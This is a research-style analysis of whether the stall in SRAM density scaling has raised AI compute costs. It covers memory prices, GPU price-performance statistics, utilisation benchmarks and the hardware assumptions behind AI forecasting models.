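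Nvidia is passing the increase on to customers. *Nvidia's AI Server Price Hike* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) reports that Nvidia told major customers in August that its AI server systems would cost over 15 percent more from early 2027, mainly because of memory. Until then, Nvidia has to absorb some of the cost because it can't easily raise prices on existing orders. *엔비디아도 못 피한 메모리값 급등…삼성·하이닉스 협상력 강화* (박, 2026) reports that Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.9 percent to between 71 and 72 percent in the quarter ending in January 2027, which would raise its costs per dollar of revenue by about 14 percent. It plans to charge more for new orders and bring its margin back to 72 or 73 percent over the following fiscal year.

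Ferreira (2026), in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%*, reports that other manufacturers raised prices by up to 45% months after customers had signed contracts. The main cause was ordinary memory for the servers' central processors, not HBM.

Estimates differ on how much memory contributes to the cost of Nvidia's 72-GPU Vera Rubin rack. TrendForce (2026) relays an estimate by GF Securities that memory could make up 29 percent of the rack's $2.1 million in materials, compared with the 20 percent Nvidia prefers. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* gives a memory cost of $24,297 for each group of two GPUs and one central processor. The rack has 36 such groups, so its memory would cost about $875,000, or 42 percent of the same $2.1 million. Both estimates include ordinary DRAM, and neither lists SRAM.

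Customers pay far more than the cost of materials. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* cites Morgan Stanley's estimates of $7.8 million for the rack and about $55,000 for each GPU. Bernstein estimates $9.1 million for the rack.

### What cloud companies are paying

Amazon raised its 2026 capital spending plan by about $20 billion, to $220 billion, and attributed the increase to memory (Chen, 2026, *Amazon lifts 2026 capex to US$220 billion*). Epoch AI reports that higher component prices account for about $25 billion of Microsoft's planned $190 billion for fiscal 2026, and that Meta cited them when it raised its own spending range by $10 billion. The $20 billion is 9 percent of Amazon's budget, and the $25 billion is 13 percent of Microsoft's.

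Analysts estimate a much higher share for memory as a whole. In April 2026, SemiAnalysis expected memory to account for 30 percent of the largest cloud companies' spending that year, up from about 8 percent in 2023 and 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30 percent of hyperscaler spending this year*. In August, TrendForce estimated the share, including flash storage, at 47 percent for 2026 and 68 percent for 2027.

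The 68 percent figure is hard to believe. TrendForce expects total spending to rise by 50 percent in 2027. If memory's share also rose from 47 to 68 percent, spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment, would fall by about 9 percent. Yet TrendForce expects shipments of AI chips to grow by 54 percent that year.

Much of this money buys memory for ordinary servers and storage, which is unrelated to the SRAM inside AI chips. The totals show how much memory prices now matter to the cost of a data centre, but they can't be used to measure the effect of stalled SRAM scaling.

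### How HBM ties compute to the DRAM market

A designer who uses more HBM in place of SRAM also changes suppliers. TSMC makes the SRAM on its logic wafers as part of the processor. HBM comes from SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, which make it in the same factories as DRAM for servers, phones and laptops. A shortage of any kind of DRAM can therefore raise the price of AI compute, even if the processor's design and manufacture haven't changed.

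Sean reports that a gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. The more expensive ordinary DRAM becomes, the more income a manufacturer gives up by making HBM. By early 2026, manufacturers earned more per wafer from ordinary server modules than from HBM, according to TrendForce, so customers who wanted more HBM had to offer enough to make up the difference. The growth of HBM also adds to the shortage. TrendForce expects HBM to take 30 percent of the three companies' DRAM wafers by the end of 2027, up from 18 percent at the end of 2025.

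AI companies have more room to outbid other buyers for logic wafers than for HBM. Epoch AI estimates that the four large AI chip designers used over 90 percent of the world's HBM supply in 2025 but only about 12 percent of the advanced logic supply. They could get more logic wafers by offering TSMC more money than phone makers did, but more HBM required new production or wafers taken from ordinary DRAM.

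Shortages also change what designers can build. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reports that Nvidia is considering stacks of eight DRAM dies instead of twelve for Rubin Ultra, the successor to Rubin. If the number of stacks stayed the same, the planned 384 gigabytes would drop to 256, and the same supply of DRAM dies would be enough for 50 percent more GPUs. But 박 (2026) explains in *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* that each gigabyte would cost 10 to 20 percent more, because every stack needs a base die whatever its height.

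Relying on SRAM instead would expose the cost of compute to TSMC's prices, which are also rising. But the reported increase for scarce N3 wafers in 2026 is up to 15 percent, far below the 122 percent forecast for HBM in 2027. Extra SRAM would therefore become cheaper relative to HBM. At the B200's SRAM cost of $390 per gigabyte and HBM's forecast average price for 2027, SRAM would cost 13 times as much as HBM, down from 26 times.

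### How much HBM spending the stall could explain

If designers bought HBM to make up for flat SRAM, part of their spending on HBM is an indirect cost of the stall. The square-root law implies that flat SRAM raises the bandwidth a chip needs by at most about 25 percent on the move from N5 to N3E. If designers get that bandwidth by adding HBM stacks, the added stacks make up at most about a fifth of the total.

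In 2025, SRAM's failure to shrink as fast as logic could have affected very little of the spending on accelerators. Nvidia's H100 and B200 both use processes of the N5 family, so neither logic nor SRAM shrank much between them, and SRAM can't have fallen behind. The H200 has the same processor die as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of HBM instead of 80. The B300 likewise added HBM without a new process.

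The 3-nanometre chips in Epoch AI's data were mainly AMD's MI350 series and Google's Ironwood. AMD and Google together used about 15 percent of a $35 billion HBM market in 2025. Even if all of that HBM went into 3-nanometre chips, a fifth of it would be about $1 billion, or 3 percent of what the four companies spent on HBM.

The ceiling matters more for Rubin, which is made on N3. A fifth of its HBM would cost $1,400 to $2,500 at TrendForce's 2027 prices, or 2.5 to 4.6 percent of Morgan Stanley's $55,000 estimate. The true amount could be anywhere from zero to that ceiling, because Nvidia may have chosen 288 gigabytes for other reasons and got much of the extra bandwidth from faster stacks.

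Other causes are large enough to explain the growth in HBM spending without the stall in SRAM scaling. The four companies made more chips in 2025 and put more memory in each. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) adds that US export controls cut off Chinese buyers, which left more of the supply for American designers. TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026) attributes rising demand for memory to the shift from training models to running them.

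Spending data can't separate these causes from the stall. Every stack of HBM provides both capacity and bandwidth, but only the bandwidth can make up for missing SRAM. SRAM cells stopped shrinking at about the same time for every designer that uses TSMC, so there is no comparison group. There is also no useful earlier period to compare with, because Epoch AI's figures begin in 2024, after TSMC had introduced N3 and demand for language models had risen sharply. Separating the causes would require chip designers' own simulations of how much HBM they would have chosen if SRAM had been denser.

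## Price-performance statistics: whether a slowdown is visible

Published statistics show no slowdown in the growth of performance per dollar since SRAM stopped shrinking. There should be one if the stall in SRAM scaling were making AI compute much more expensive. The largest recent jump in performance per dollar came with a generation of Nvidia GPUs that used no new class of process. But the statistics are too noisy to reveal an effect of the size calculated above, so they don't prove that the stall is harmless. Nearly all of them also measure a chip's theoretical peak speed rather than its speed in use.

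### The series and what they measure

The largest GPU dataset is in a 2022 Epoch AI study of 470 models that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. Epoch AI divided each model's peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic by its price and fitted an exponential trend, which had a doubling time of 2.46 years. For 26 models that researchers used for machine learning, the doubling time was 2.07 years. Epoch AI thinks it was shorter partly because laboratories moved to better GPUs over time. For the 57 models with the best performance per dollar in their month of release, the doubling time was 2.95 years.

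*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025 and gives prices for about two-thirds of them. It uses 16-bit speed, or 32-bit speed for the years before Nvidia built 16-bit hardware. Its trend therefore includes two large one-off gains, from 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and from matrix units in 2017. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits two trends to Epoch AI's hardware data, one for 16-bit speed and one for speed in the narrowest number format each GPU supports.

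The newest series, published by Epoch AI in 2026, covers 24 AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 and gives more weight to chips that buyers spent more on. The table converts all the results into yearly growth in performance per dollar, with any published uncertainty in brackets.

| Series | Chips | Measure of performance | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs | 32-bit speed | 33 percent (29–36) |
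| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 machine-learning GPUs | 32-bit speed | 40 percent (25–57) |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 57 best-value GPUs | 32-bit speed | 26 percent (22–31) |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 16-bit speed | 41 percent |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs | off-chip memory bandwidth | 8 percent |
| Zheng and colleagues | data-centre GPUs | 16-bit speed | 43 percent |
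| Zheng and colleagues | data-centre GPUs | speed in the narrowest format | 69 percent |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips, weighted by spending | speed adjusted for number width | 49 percent (36–66) |

Memory bandwidth per dollar has grown by far the slowest, doubling in about nine years, compared with about two years for 16-bit arithmetic per dollar. The usual statistics therefore greatly overstate how quickly hardware has become cheaper for decode, which depends on bandwidth. The gap between bandwidth and arithmetic comes from DRAM and its packaging, and it opened long before SRAM cells stopped shrinking.

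Epoch AI's 2022 study and 2026 series measure performance differently, so their growth rates of 33 and 49 percent a year don't show that progress sped up. The 2022 study counts only 32-bit operations, which leaves out most of what Nvidia has added for AI. The 2026 series multiplies a chip's operations per second by the width of the numbers in bits, so a 4-bit operation counts half as much as an 8-bit one.

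The series also weight chips differently. In the 2022 study, a little-used graphics card counts as much as the A100. In the 2026 series, the average can rise because buyers switch to better chips, even if no chip improves. It can also fall because of US export rules. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with those rules, offers a third of the H100's performance per dollar and made up about a tenth of spending in late 2024.

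Finally, the 2026 series prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, because neither company sold its chips to outsiders in those years. It uses the selling price for Nvidia's chips, which includes Nvidia's profit. This makes TPU v6e look 5.9 times as good a buy as an H100. But leaving out TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 lowers the late-2025 average by only about 6 percent. Some older TPUs remain in that average, in a mixed group that Epoch AI doesn't break down.

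### A jump without a new process

In the 2026 series, performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, to Blackwell, which includes the B200 and B300. Nvidia sells these two chips in racks of 72 as the GB200 and GB300. The averages below are calculated from Epoch AI's quarterly data and scaled so that the H100 at its 2025 price equals 1.

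| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | 0.92 | none |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 0.98 | none |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.29 | 20 percent |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 1.96 | 60 percent |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.32 | 79 percent |

By late 2025, the GB200 offered 1.8 times the H100's performance per dollar and the GB300 2.3 times. If Blackwell GPUs had been no better value than the H100, the average in the last quarter would have been 1.42, so Blackwell's advantage accounts for two-thirds of the rise since mid-2024.

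Hopper and Blackwell both use N5-family processes, so the gain must come mainly from something other than denser logic or SRAM. The GB200 does 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as the H100 because it has two dies instead of one, and each does about 1.25 times as much as the H100's. Epoch AI's figures imply a GB200 price of about $37,000, 1.4 times the $26,000 it uses for the H100. Nvidia was able to sell twice as much silicon for 40 percent more money because the dies account for so little of a GPU's price.

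Between the A100 and the H100, Nvidia moved from a 7-nanometre process to the N5 family, while SRAM was still shrinking. Yet in early 2023 the H100 offered only 27 percent more performance per dollar than the A100, because it was 3.2 times as fast by Epoch AI's measure but cost 2.5 times as much. In *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, Patel and Nishball (2024) also called the H100's gain in performance per dollar of total cost poor, and blamed its price. The next generation brought a large improvement without denser SRAM or logic. Over a few years, pricing and the number of dies in a package can easily outweigh the manufacturing process.

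The H100's performance per dollar rose by 25 percent from early 2023 to late 2025 although the chip did not change, because Epoch AI lowers the price it uses from $30,000 to $26,000 and adjusts for inflation. Prices can also rise. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* that Nvidia's customers expect an increase of that size in early 2027. A 15 percent increase would cut an unchanged chip's performance per dollar by 13 percent.

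The effect of flat SRAM would be hard to see against swings of this size. Shrinking SRAM would have allowed 6 to 16 percent more compute on N3E, or 1.5 to 3.8 percent a year over the four years from the H100 to Rubin. Losing that would reduce annual growth of 49 percent to 47 or 44 percent, both well inside Epoch AI's interval of 36 to 66 percent. The 2022 study has a narrower interval, but that precision required 15 years of data.

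The series also ends too early to show much effect from the stall. Its 3-nanometre chips, mainly AMD's MI350 series and Google's Ironwood, are in Epoch AI's mixed group of other chips, which accounted for 15 percent of spending in the last quarter of 2025. Nearly all the remaining spending went to chips from before the stall.

### Rubin, and why the number format matters

Rubin, made on the N3 process family, is the first Nvidia data-centre GPU that could show the effect. Whether growth in performance per dollar has slowed with Rubin depends on the number format. The next table uses Morgan Stanley's estimate of $55,000 for a Rubin GPU and ignores inflation since 2025. Its last column follows Epoch AI's method, which takes each chip's best format and adjusts for its bit width.

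| GPU | 16-bit arithmetic per dollar | 8-bit arithmetic per dollar | Best format, adjusted for width |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GB200 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| GB300 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Rubin | 1.9 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

Rubin provides only 8 percent more 16-bit arithmetic per dollar than the GB200, but 2.4 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per dollar. The small 16-bit gain should not be blamed on SRAM, because Rubin does 1.6 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as the GB200, about what the denser logic would allow. It does 3.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia evidently devoted the new transistors mainly to narrow formats, while the price of the whole product went up.

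The GB300's advantage over the GB200 also depends on 4-bit arithmetic. Halving the width of the numbers usually doubles a chip's speed, and in that case Epoch AI's adjustment cancels the gain. But Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the B300 is 3.1 times as fast at 4 bits as at 8. With 8-bit numbers, the GB300 is worse value than the GB200, because it costs more and is no faster. (Its extra HBM, which the series doesn't count, may still justify the price.)

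Rubin's score in the last column also depends on the figure chosen for its 4-bit matrix arithmetic. Lockwood, whose website collects specifications of data-centre hardware, lists both 35 petaflops and the 50 petaflops that Nvidia advertises. The higher figure would raise the score from 4.2 to 6.0.

### Where Nvidia's gains came from

In a conference talk, *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally attributed a thousandfold gain in the company's peak inference speed per GPU over ten years to four factors. A year later, *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extended the comparison to the B200, bringing the gain to 5,000 times. Because the factors multiply, the last column gives each one's share of the logarithm of the total gain.

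| Source of the gain | From the K20X (2012) to the H100 | From the K20X to the B200 | Share of the gain to the B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower number formats | 16 times | 32 times | 41 percent |
| Specialised instructions | 12.5 times | 12.5 times | 30 percent |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 times | 3 times | 13 percent |
| Sparsity | 2 times | 2 times | 8 percent |
| Larger die area | – | 2 times | 8 percent |
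| All factors multiplied | 1,000 times | 4,800 times | 100 percent |

A threefold gain from the process over twelve years is about 10 percent a year, while overall speed doubled every year. If the process contributed so little when SRAM was still shrinking, losing part of that contribution should matter little now.

That argument is too strong because the factors aren't independent. TSMC's SRAM cell shrank to a sixth of its area between 28 nanometres and N5, and logic shrank further, so Dally's factor of 2.5 can't be the gain in density. It more likely describes how much faster or more efficient a given circuit became. The benefit of the extra transistors is counted under other factors in his table, since Nvidia could build large matrix units only because a die had room for them. Nvidia also has an interest in crediting its designers over TSMC. *Heeding Huang's Law*, the company's own account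 of the talk, contrasts the inventiveness behind its GPUs with an earlier generation of engineers' reliance on physics.

*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) cites a 3,600-fold increase in the performance of Google's largest TPU systems as evidence against the "accelerator wall", the view that specialised chips use up their design improvements within a generation or two and then depend on denser transistors. The largest systems also grew to 36 times as many chips, so performance per chip rose 100-fold, partly because of the move from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. That is still a large gain for a period in which transistor density grew much more slowly, but it doesn't measure performance per dollar.

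Nvidia may not be able to repeat one of its largest gains, which came from specialised instructions. These save energy that a GPU would otherwise spend fetching and decoding commands. Dally's slides list this overhead as about 30 picojoules per instruction (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule), which is 20 times the 1.5 picojoules needed for a simple 16-bit multiply-and-add. An instruction that multiplies whole blocks of 8-bit numbers does 160 picojoules of work, and Dally gives its overhead as 16 percent. Removing all of that overhead would improve efficiency by a factor of at most 1.16, compared with the 12.5 already gained.

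Narrower number formats have helped so much because a multiplier's area shrinks faster than the width of the numbers it handles. In the 45-nanometre designs on Dally's slides, a 32-bit integer multiplier covers 3,495 square micrometres and an 8-bit one covers 282, about a twelfth of the area for a quarter of the width. But Nvidia has already gone from 32 bits to 4, and Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that widths can keep falling.

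Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia's hardware doubles its speed if at least two of every four values are zero, but some models lose accuracy when they meet this condition. Dally hopes to use sparser patterns and to skip zeros in intermediate results as well as in weights. Adding die area is the easiest gain to repeat, since Nvidia can put more dies in a package. Because each die costs money, this improves performance per dollar only while the rest of the product's price grows more slowly than the number of dies.

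Dally expects better sparsity, number formats and data movement to make hardware about ten times more efficient, but he gives no date. Over the previous twelve years, efficiency rose 1,250-fold. If he is right, the manufacturing process will matter relatively more than it did in the past, and so will the part of the die that has stopped shrinking.

### Peak speed and speed in use

Peak speed assumes that a chip's arithmetic units never wait. If a shortage of SRAM left them idle for an extra tenth of the time, each useful operation would cost 11 percent more, but the chip's peak speed and its place in Epoch AI's series would stay the same. Peak speed is also optimistic because Nvidia calculates it at a boost clock that, as Del Sozzo and colleagues note, a GPU can keep up only briefly before it exceeds its power limit.

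Scarce memory should lower utilisation, the share of peak speed that goes into calculations the model needs. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) tracks utilisation on 128 H100s training a model the size of GPT-3 with successive versions of Nvidia's software.

| Number format | Utilisation in January 2024 | Utilisation in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 34 percent | 54 percent |
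| 8-bit | 29.5 percent | 39.5 percent |

Better software made the same GPUs more than 50 percent faster at 16 bits and 34 percent faster at 8 bits. At 8 bits, the cost of training on a million tokens fell from 72 to 54 cents. Series based on peak speed don't include these gains, and gains of that size would hide a loss of several percent caused by scarce SRAM.

The lower utilisation at 8 bits shows that training speeds up less than arithmetic does. The H100's peak speed is twice as high at 8 bits as at 16, but by December the 8-bit runs were only 1.46 times as fast as the 16-bit runs. On Llama 3-405B, with utilisation of 43 percent at 8 bits and 54 percent at 16, the factor was 1.6. Data that arrives too slowly could explain part of the shortfall, but so could communication between GPUs or steps that still run at higher precision. These measurements can't separate the causes.

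Utilisation does not appear to fall with every generation. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024) found higher utilisation on the A100 than on the older V100 when training a model with 7 billion weights, and attributes this to both better hardware and better-tuned software. In the industry benchmark results in Dally's 2023 slides, the H100 trained up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 had in its first submission, and software alone had since made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast. Dividing the two gives a 2.7-fold gain from the new chip, somewhat less than the 3.2-fold increase in peak speed. The 6.7 and 2.5 figures are both best cases, though, and may come from different tests.

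For Blackwell, the comparison has to include servers, networks and electricity as well as the GPU. Patel and Nishball estimate that, with these included, a GB200 costs 1.6 times as much as an H100 over its life, so it has to be more than 1.6 times as fast to be better value. Its peak speed is well over 1.6 times the H100's. But when they wrote in August 2025, even the leading laboratories couldn't yet complete very large training runs on it, because its software was immature and its connections were unreliable. By Epoch AI's count, buyers had spent about $44 billion on GB200s by mid-2025. The 2026 series counts those GPUs at their full peak speed from the quarter they were sold.

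Measured gains in inference price-performance have been larger than chip specifications suggest. SemiAnalysis runs open-weight models on different chips and divides the hourly cost of owning each chip by the tokens it produces. Its *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 · Performance per Dollar* and *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* compare the GB200 with the H100, and its *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar* compares the GB300 with the B200. Ibarra and colleagues compare Rubin with the GB200, using early results from engineering samples.

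| Newer chip and older chip | Model | Tokens per dollar on the newer chip |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 and H100 | MiniMax M2.5/M2.7, 8-bit | 2.2 to 3.2 times as many |
| GB200 and H100 | DeepSeek R1 | 7 to 20 times as many |
| GB300 and B200 | GLM 5/5.1, 4-bit | 0.5 to 3.3 times as many |
| Rubin and GB200 | DeepSeek R1 | 5 times as many |

The ranges reflect differences in how fast each user receives tokens. The GB300 has a large advantage over the B200 when it serves many users slowly but costs twice as much per token at the highest speed tested, so a single figure for performance per dollar can't describe how they compare.

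Memory capacity and networking probably explain much of the gap on DeepSeek R1. At one byte each, the model's roughly 670 billion weights don't fit in the 640 gigabytes of HBM in an eight-GPU H100 server. A GB200 rack connects 72 GPUs with much more HBM, so it can hold the model and serve large batches. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Wants Everyone To Rethink AI TCO* reports that Nvidia now urges customers to compare chips by cost per token instead of peak operations per dollar. These measurements support that advice, although it also suits Nvidia's interest in selling whole racks.

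Rubin's fivefold gain is about twice its gain in peak 8-bit speed per dollar, so the first Nvidia GPU to encounter the SRAM stall shows no slowdown in this test. But the test is weak evidence about SRAM, because it includes decode, which extra SRAM hardly speeds up. A shortage of SRAM would be easier to see in training or prefill. The best test would compare the utilisation of the GB200 and Rubin on the same training job, with equally mature software.

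Most users of AI compute don't pay purchase prices, either. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the rental price of a B200 in late November at $9.52 an hour, after rising 4.7 percent in a week. In July, SemiAnalysis estimated that owning a B200 costs a large cloud company $1.73 an hour. The $9.52 is an implied price, not one taken from actual contracts, but if it is roughly right, renters pay several times what the hardware costs. A change of a few percent in the cost of the silicon would hardly be noticeable in such a market.

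### The price of a given capability

The price of AI can fall much faster than that of hardware, because developers keep finding ways to get the same answers with less computation. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly AI prices fell between April 2024 and November 2025. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token, then estimated how the cost of a given score changed over time. Their main results cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

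The benchmarks test graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond), competition mathematics (AIME) and software repair (SWE-bench Verified). The table gives the factor by which the price of a given score fell each year, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, after removing hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 | 3.2 |
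| AIME | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7–32) | – | – |

Anyone can offer an open-weight model, so competition should already keep its price close to cost. Gundlach and colleagues therefore attribute the faster price decline across all models to shrinking profit margins. After removing hardware gains from the open-weight decline, they attribute the remaining factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms.

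Gundlach and colleagues took the hardware gain from the 2024 edition of Epoch AI's price-performance data, which calculates the price of a GPU as one-eighth of the price of a whole eight-GPU server. They read the gain as a 30 percent fall in cost each year, but the title of Epoch AI's data describes a 30 percent annual rise in performance per dollar, which is a fall in cost of only 23 percent. With that correction, the algorithmic factor is about 3.5 instead of 3.2.

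On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for 15 to 21 percent of the fall in the first two rows, even with the larger figure. If flat SRAM slowed hardware progress by 3.8 percent a year, the top of the range calculated above, the price of a given GPQA-Diamond score would fall by a factor of 5.1 a year instead of 5.3. The uncertainty is many times larger than this difference. The results also depend on which models are included. For all open-weight models, including those that were never good value, the price of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell by a factor of 1.2 a year, and the interval includes no fall.

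Over the same period, running the best available model on these benchmarks became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year, because newer models were larger and generated more tokens before answering.

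## Forecasting models: what they assume about hardware, and how much flat SRAM would change

Many forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability start from how much computing power developers can buy, which depends on their budgets and on hardware price-performance. Overlooking a serious hardware slowdown would therefore make a forecast's dates too early. The best-known forecasts treat hardware progress as a smooth trend with no term for SRAM. Correcting for flat SRAM would at first take at most about 6 percent a year off that trend, which is small compared with the growth in spending.

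### What the forecasts assume

Four forecasts cover most of the approaches in use. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report (2020) estimates when a developer could afford to train AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu (2022), projects GPU speed up to the physical limits of transistors. Tom Davidson's takeoff model, which the funder Open Philanthropy published in 2023, estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to do a fifth of all cognitive work to all of it. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates the computing power behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress.

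| Forecast | Assumed hardware progress | Growth per year | Treatment of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | price-performance doubles every 2.5 years | 32 percent | none; a single overall rate |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | peak speed of the best GPUs doubles every 2.69 years, then stops | 29 percent | tested off-chip memory as an input and dropped it |
| Davidson, 2023 | price-performance depends on research spending | about 26 percent at first, then faster | none; research spending is the only input |
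| Dean, 2025 | price-performance rises 1.4 times a year | 40 percent | HBM limits chip production; SRAM density affects one chip |

Epoch AI quotes Cotra as choosing a rate between Moore's law, with a doubling every one to two years, and the actual progress from about 2008 to 2018, with a doubling every three to four years. According to Epoch AI's summary, her report assumes that the price of computation stops falling after dropping by a factor of a million. Cotra doesn't divide the improvement among logic, memory and other sources.

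Davidson replaced the fixed rate with a relation fitted to historical data. In that relation, as described by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), price-performance doubles about five times each time cumulative spending on hardware research doubles. Cumulative spending was growing by about 5 percent a year, which implies that price-performance doubles roughly every 2.8 years. Davidson expects annual spending to grow by 17 percent a year once AI's economic potential becomes obvious, but cumulative spending would take about eight years to reach even 10 percent annual growth. The historical data come from a time when SRAM shrank along with logic, so the model implicitly assumes that research spending will keep shrinking memory cells.

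Dean's forecast is the most specific about chips. Dean predicted that Rubin would do 2.4 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as the B200, with a factor of 1.7 coming from the move to TSMC's N3 process. That factor is higher than the 1.56 that Patel and Ahmad estimated for N3E's densest logic, and the forecast applies it to the whole die, as if everything on it shrank like logic. Rubin does only 1.6 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as the B200, because Nvidia used the new transistors mainly for narrower formats.

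Dean's forecast mentions SRAM density in a footnote about Cerebras, whose processors each take up a whole wafer. The current processor holds 44 gigabytes of SRAM. Dean assumes a 2027 successor will hold 72 gigabytes, based on an "optimistic 60% improvement in SRAM density" from N2 and possibly better packaging. By TSMC's figures, its densest SRAM macros became only 19 percent denser from N5 to N2, which would give the successor about 52 gigabytes. The difference hardly affects Dean's totals, because most of the chips he counts are Nvidia GPUs and the specialised inference chip he expects in 2027 uses HBM.

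Newer forecasts build on earlier ones. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces its approach back through Davidson's model to Cotra's report. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which estimates the world's AI computing power up to 2031, draws heavily on Dean's work, so it probably shares his assumptions about chips.

Forecasts of price-performance differ from one another by much more than SRAM could plausibly change them. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's numbers with those of superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) in a 2022 tournament. The superforecasters' median forecasts of the price of computing in 2024 and 2050 imply that price-performance doubles every 4.1 years.

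### A projection from physical limits

The 2022 projection deserves a closer look because it models the end of transistor shrinkage directly. Epoch AI used data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and looked for the features that best predict a GPU's peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic. From 21 candidates it kept two, the number of cores and the process size in nanometres:

log₁₀(speed) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size)

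Doubling the number of cores makes a GPU 1.89 times as fast, while halving the process size with the same number of cores makes it 1.32 times as fast. In the data, core counts doubled every 2.7 years and process sizes halved every 4.8 years. About 80 percent of the growth in speed therefore came from adding cores, although the extra cores fit largely because transistors shrank.

Epoch AI also tested adding the size, clock speed and bandwidth of off-chip memory to its formula. Together with the GPU's own clock speed, these raised the share of variation explained only from 95.0 to 96.8 percent. The memory variables also rise and fall with core counts, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate, so Epoch AI left them out. Leaving them out is reasonable for projecting peak speed, but it means the projection doesn't account for GPUs becoming short of memory.

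Epoch AI then sets two limits. The first is on process size, which it assumes can't fall below about 0.7 nanometres, the width of the thinnest transistor fin in a 2020 prototype. It treats values up to about 3 nanometres as plausible stopping points. The second is on how few transistors each core can use, since designers can still add cores by reducing that number after transistors stop shrinking. The lowest number in the data was 600,000 transistors per core, while GPUs used for large machine-learning experiments had at least about 2.5 million. Epoch AI drew values for both limits at random a thousand times. In the median run, transistors stop shrinking around 2030 and core counts stop rising around 2033. Peak speed levels off at between 10^14 and 10^15 operations per second.

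That ceiling applies to ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and leaves out tensor cores, the matrix units that do most AI work. The H100 already reached 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits in 2022. Epoch AI seems to have made a mistake in converting the ceiling to 10^22 to 10^23 operations per dollar. A GPU running at 10^14 operations per second does about 10^22 operations in three years, so Epoch AI's figures are totals for a whole GPU and still have to be divided by its price. For a $10,000 GPU, the result is 10^18 to 10^19 operations per dollar.

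The projection uses a single number, process size, for every transistor on the chip. Epoch AI itself calls process size a "made-up term" that is only related to real dimensions. From N5 to N2, the nominal size fell from 5 to 2 nanometers, which the formula converts to a 44 percent gain in speed at a fixed number of cores. By MediaTek's figures, logic density rose by a factor of only 1.67, equivalent to shrinking each side by 23 percent. With that shrinkage, the formula gives a gain of 11 percent. The high-current SRAM cell barely shrank, so using its dimensions would give almost no gain.

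SRAM would matter even more at the second limit. Epoch AI uses "core" to mean a small arithmetic unit. The A100 has 6,912 of these, 64 in each of its 108 larger cores. Each unit's share of the A100's registers is about 4 kilobytes, which takes about 200,000 transistors. That is a small part of the 7.8 million transistors the chip has per unit, but a third of the 600,000 at the lower end of Epoch AI's range. If a 600,000-transistor unit were built at N3E's best logic density, and its memory blocks took up four times the combined area of their cells, the registers would cover about 60 percent of it, and denser logic could shrink only the other 40 percent.

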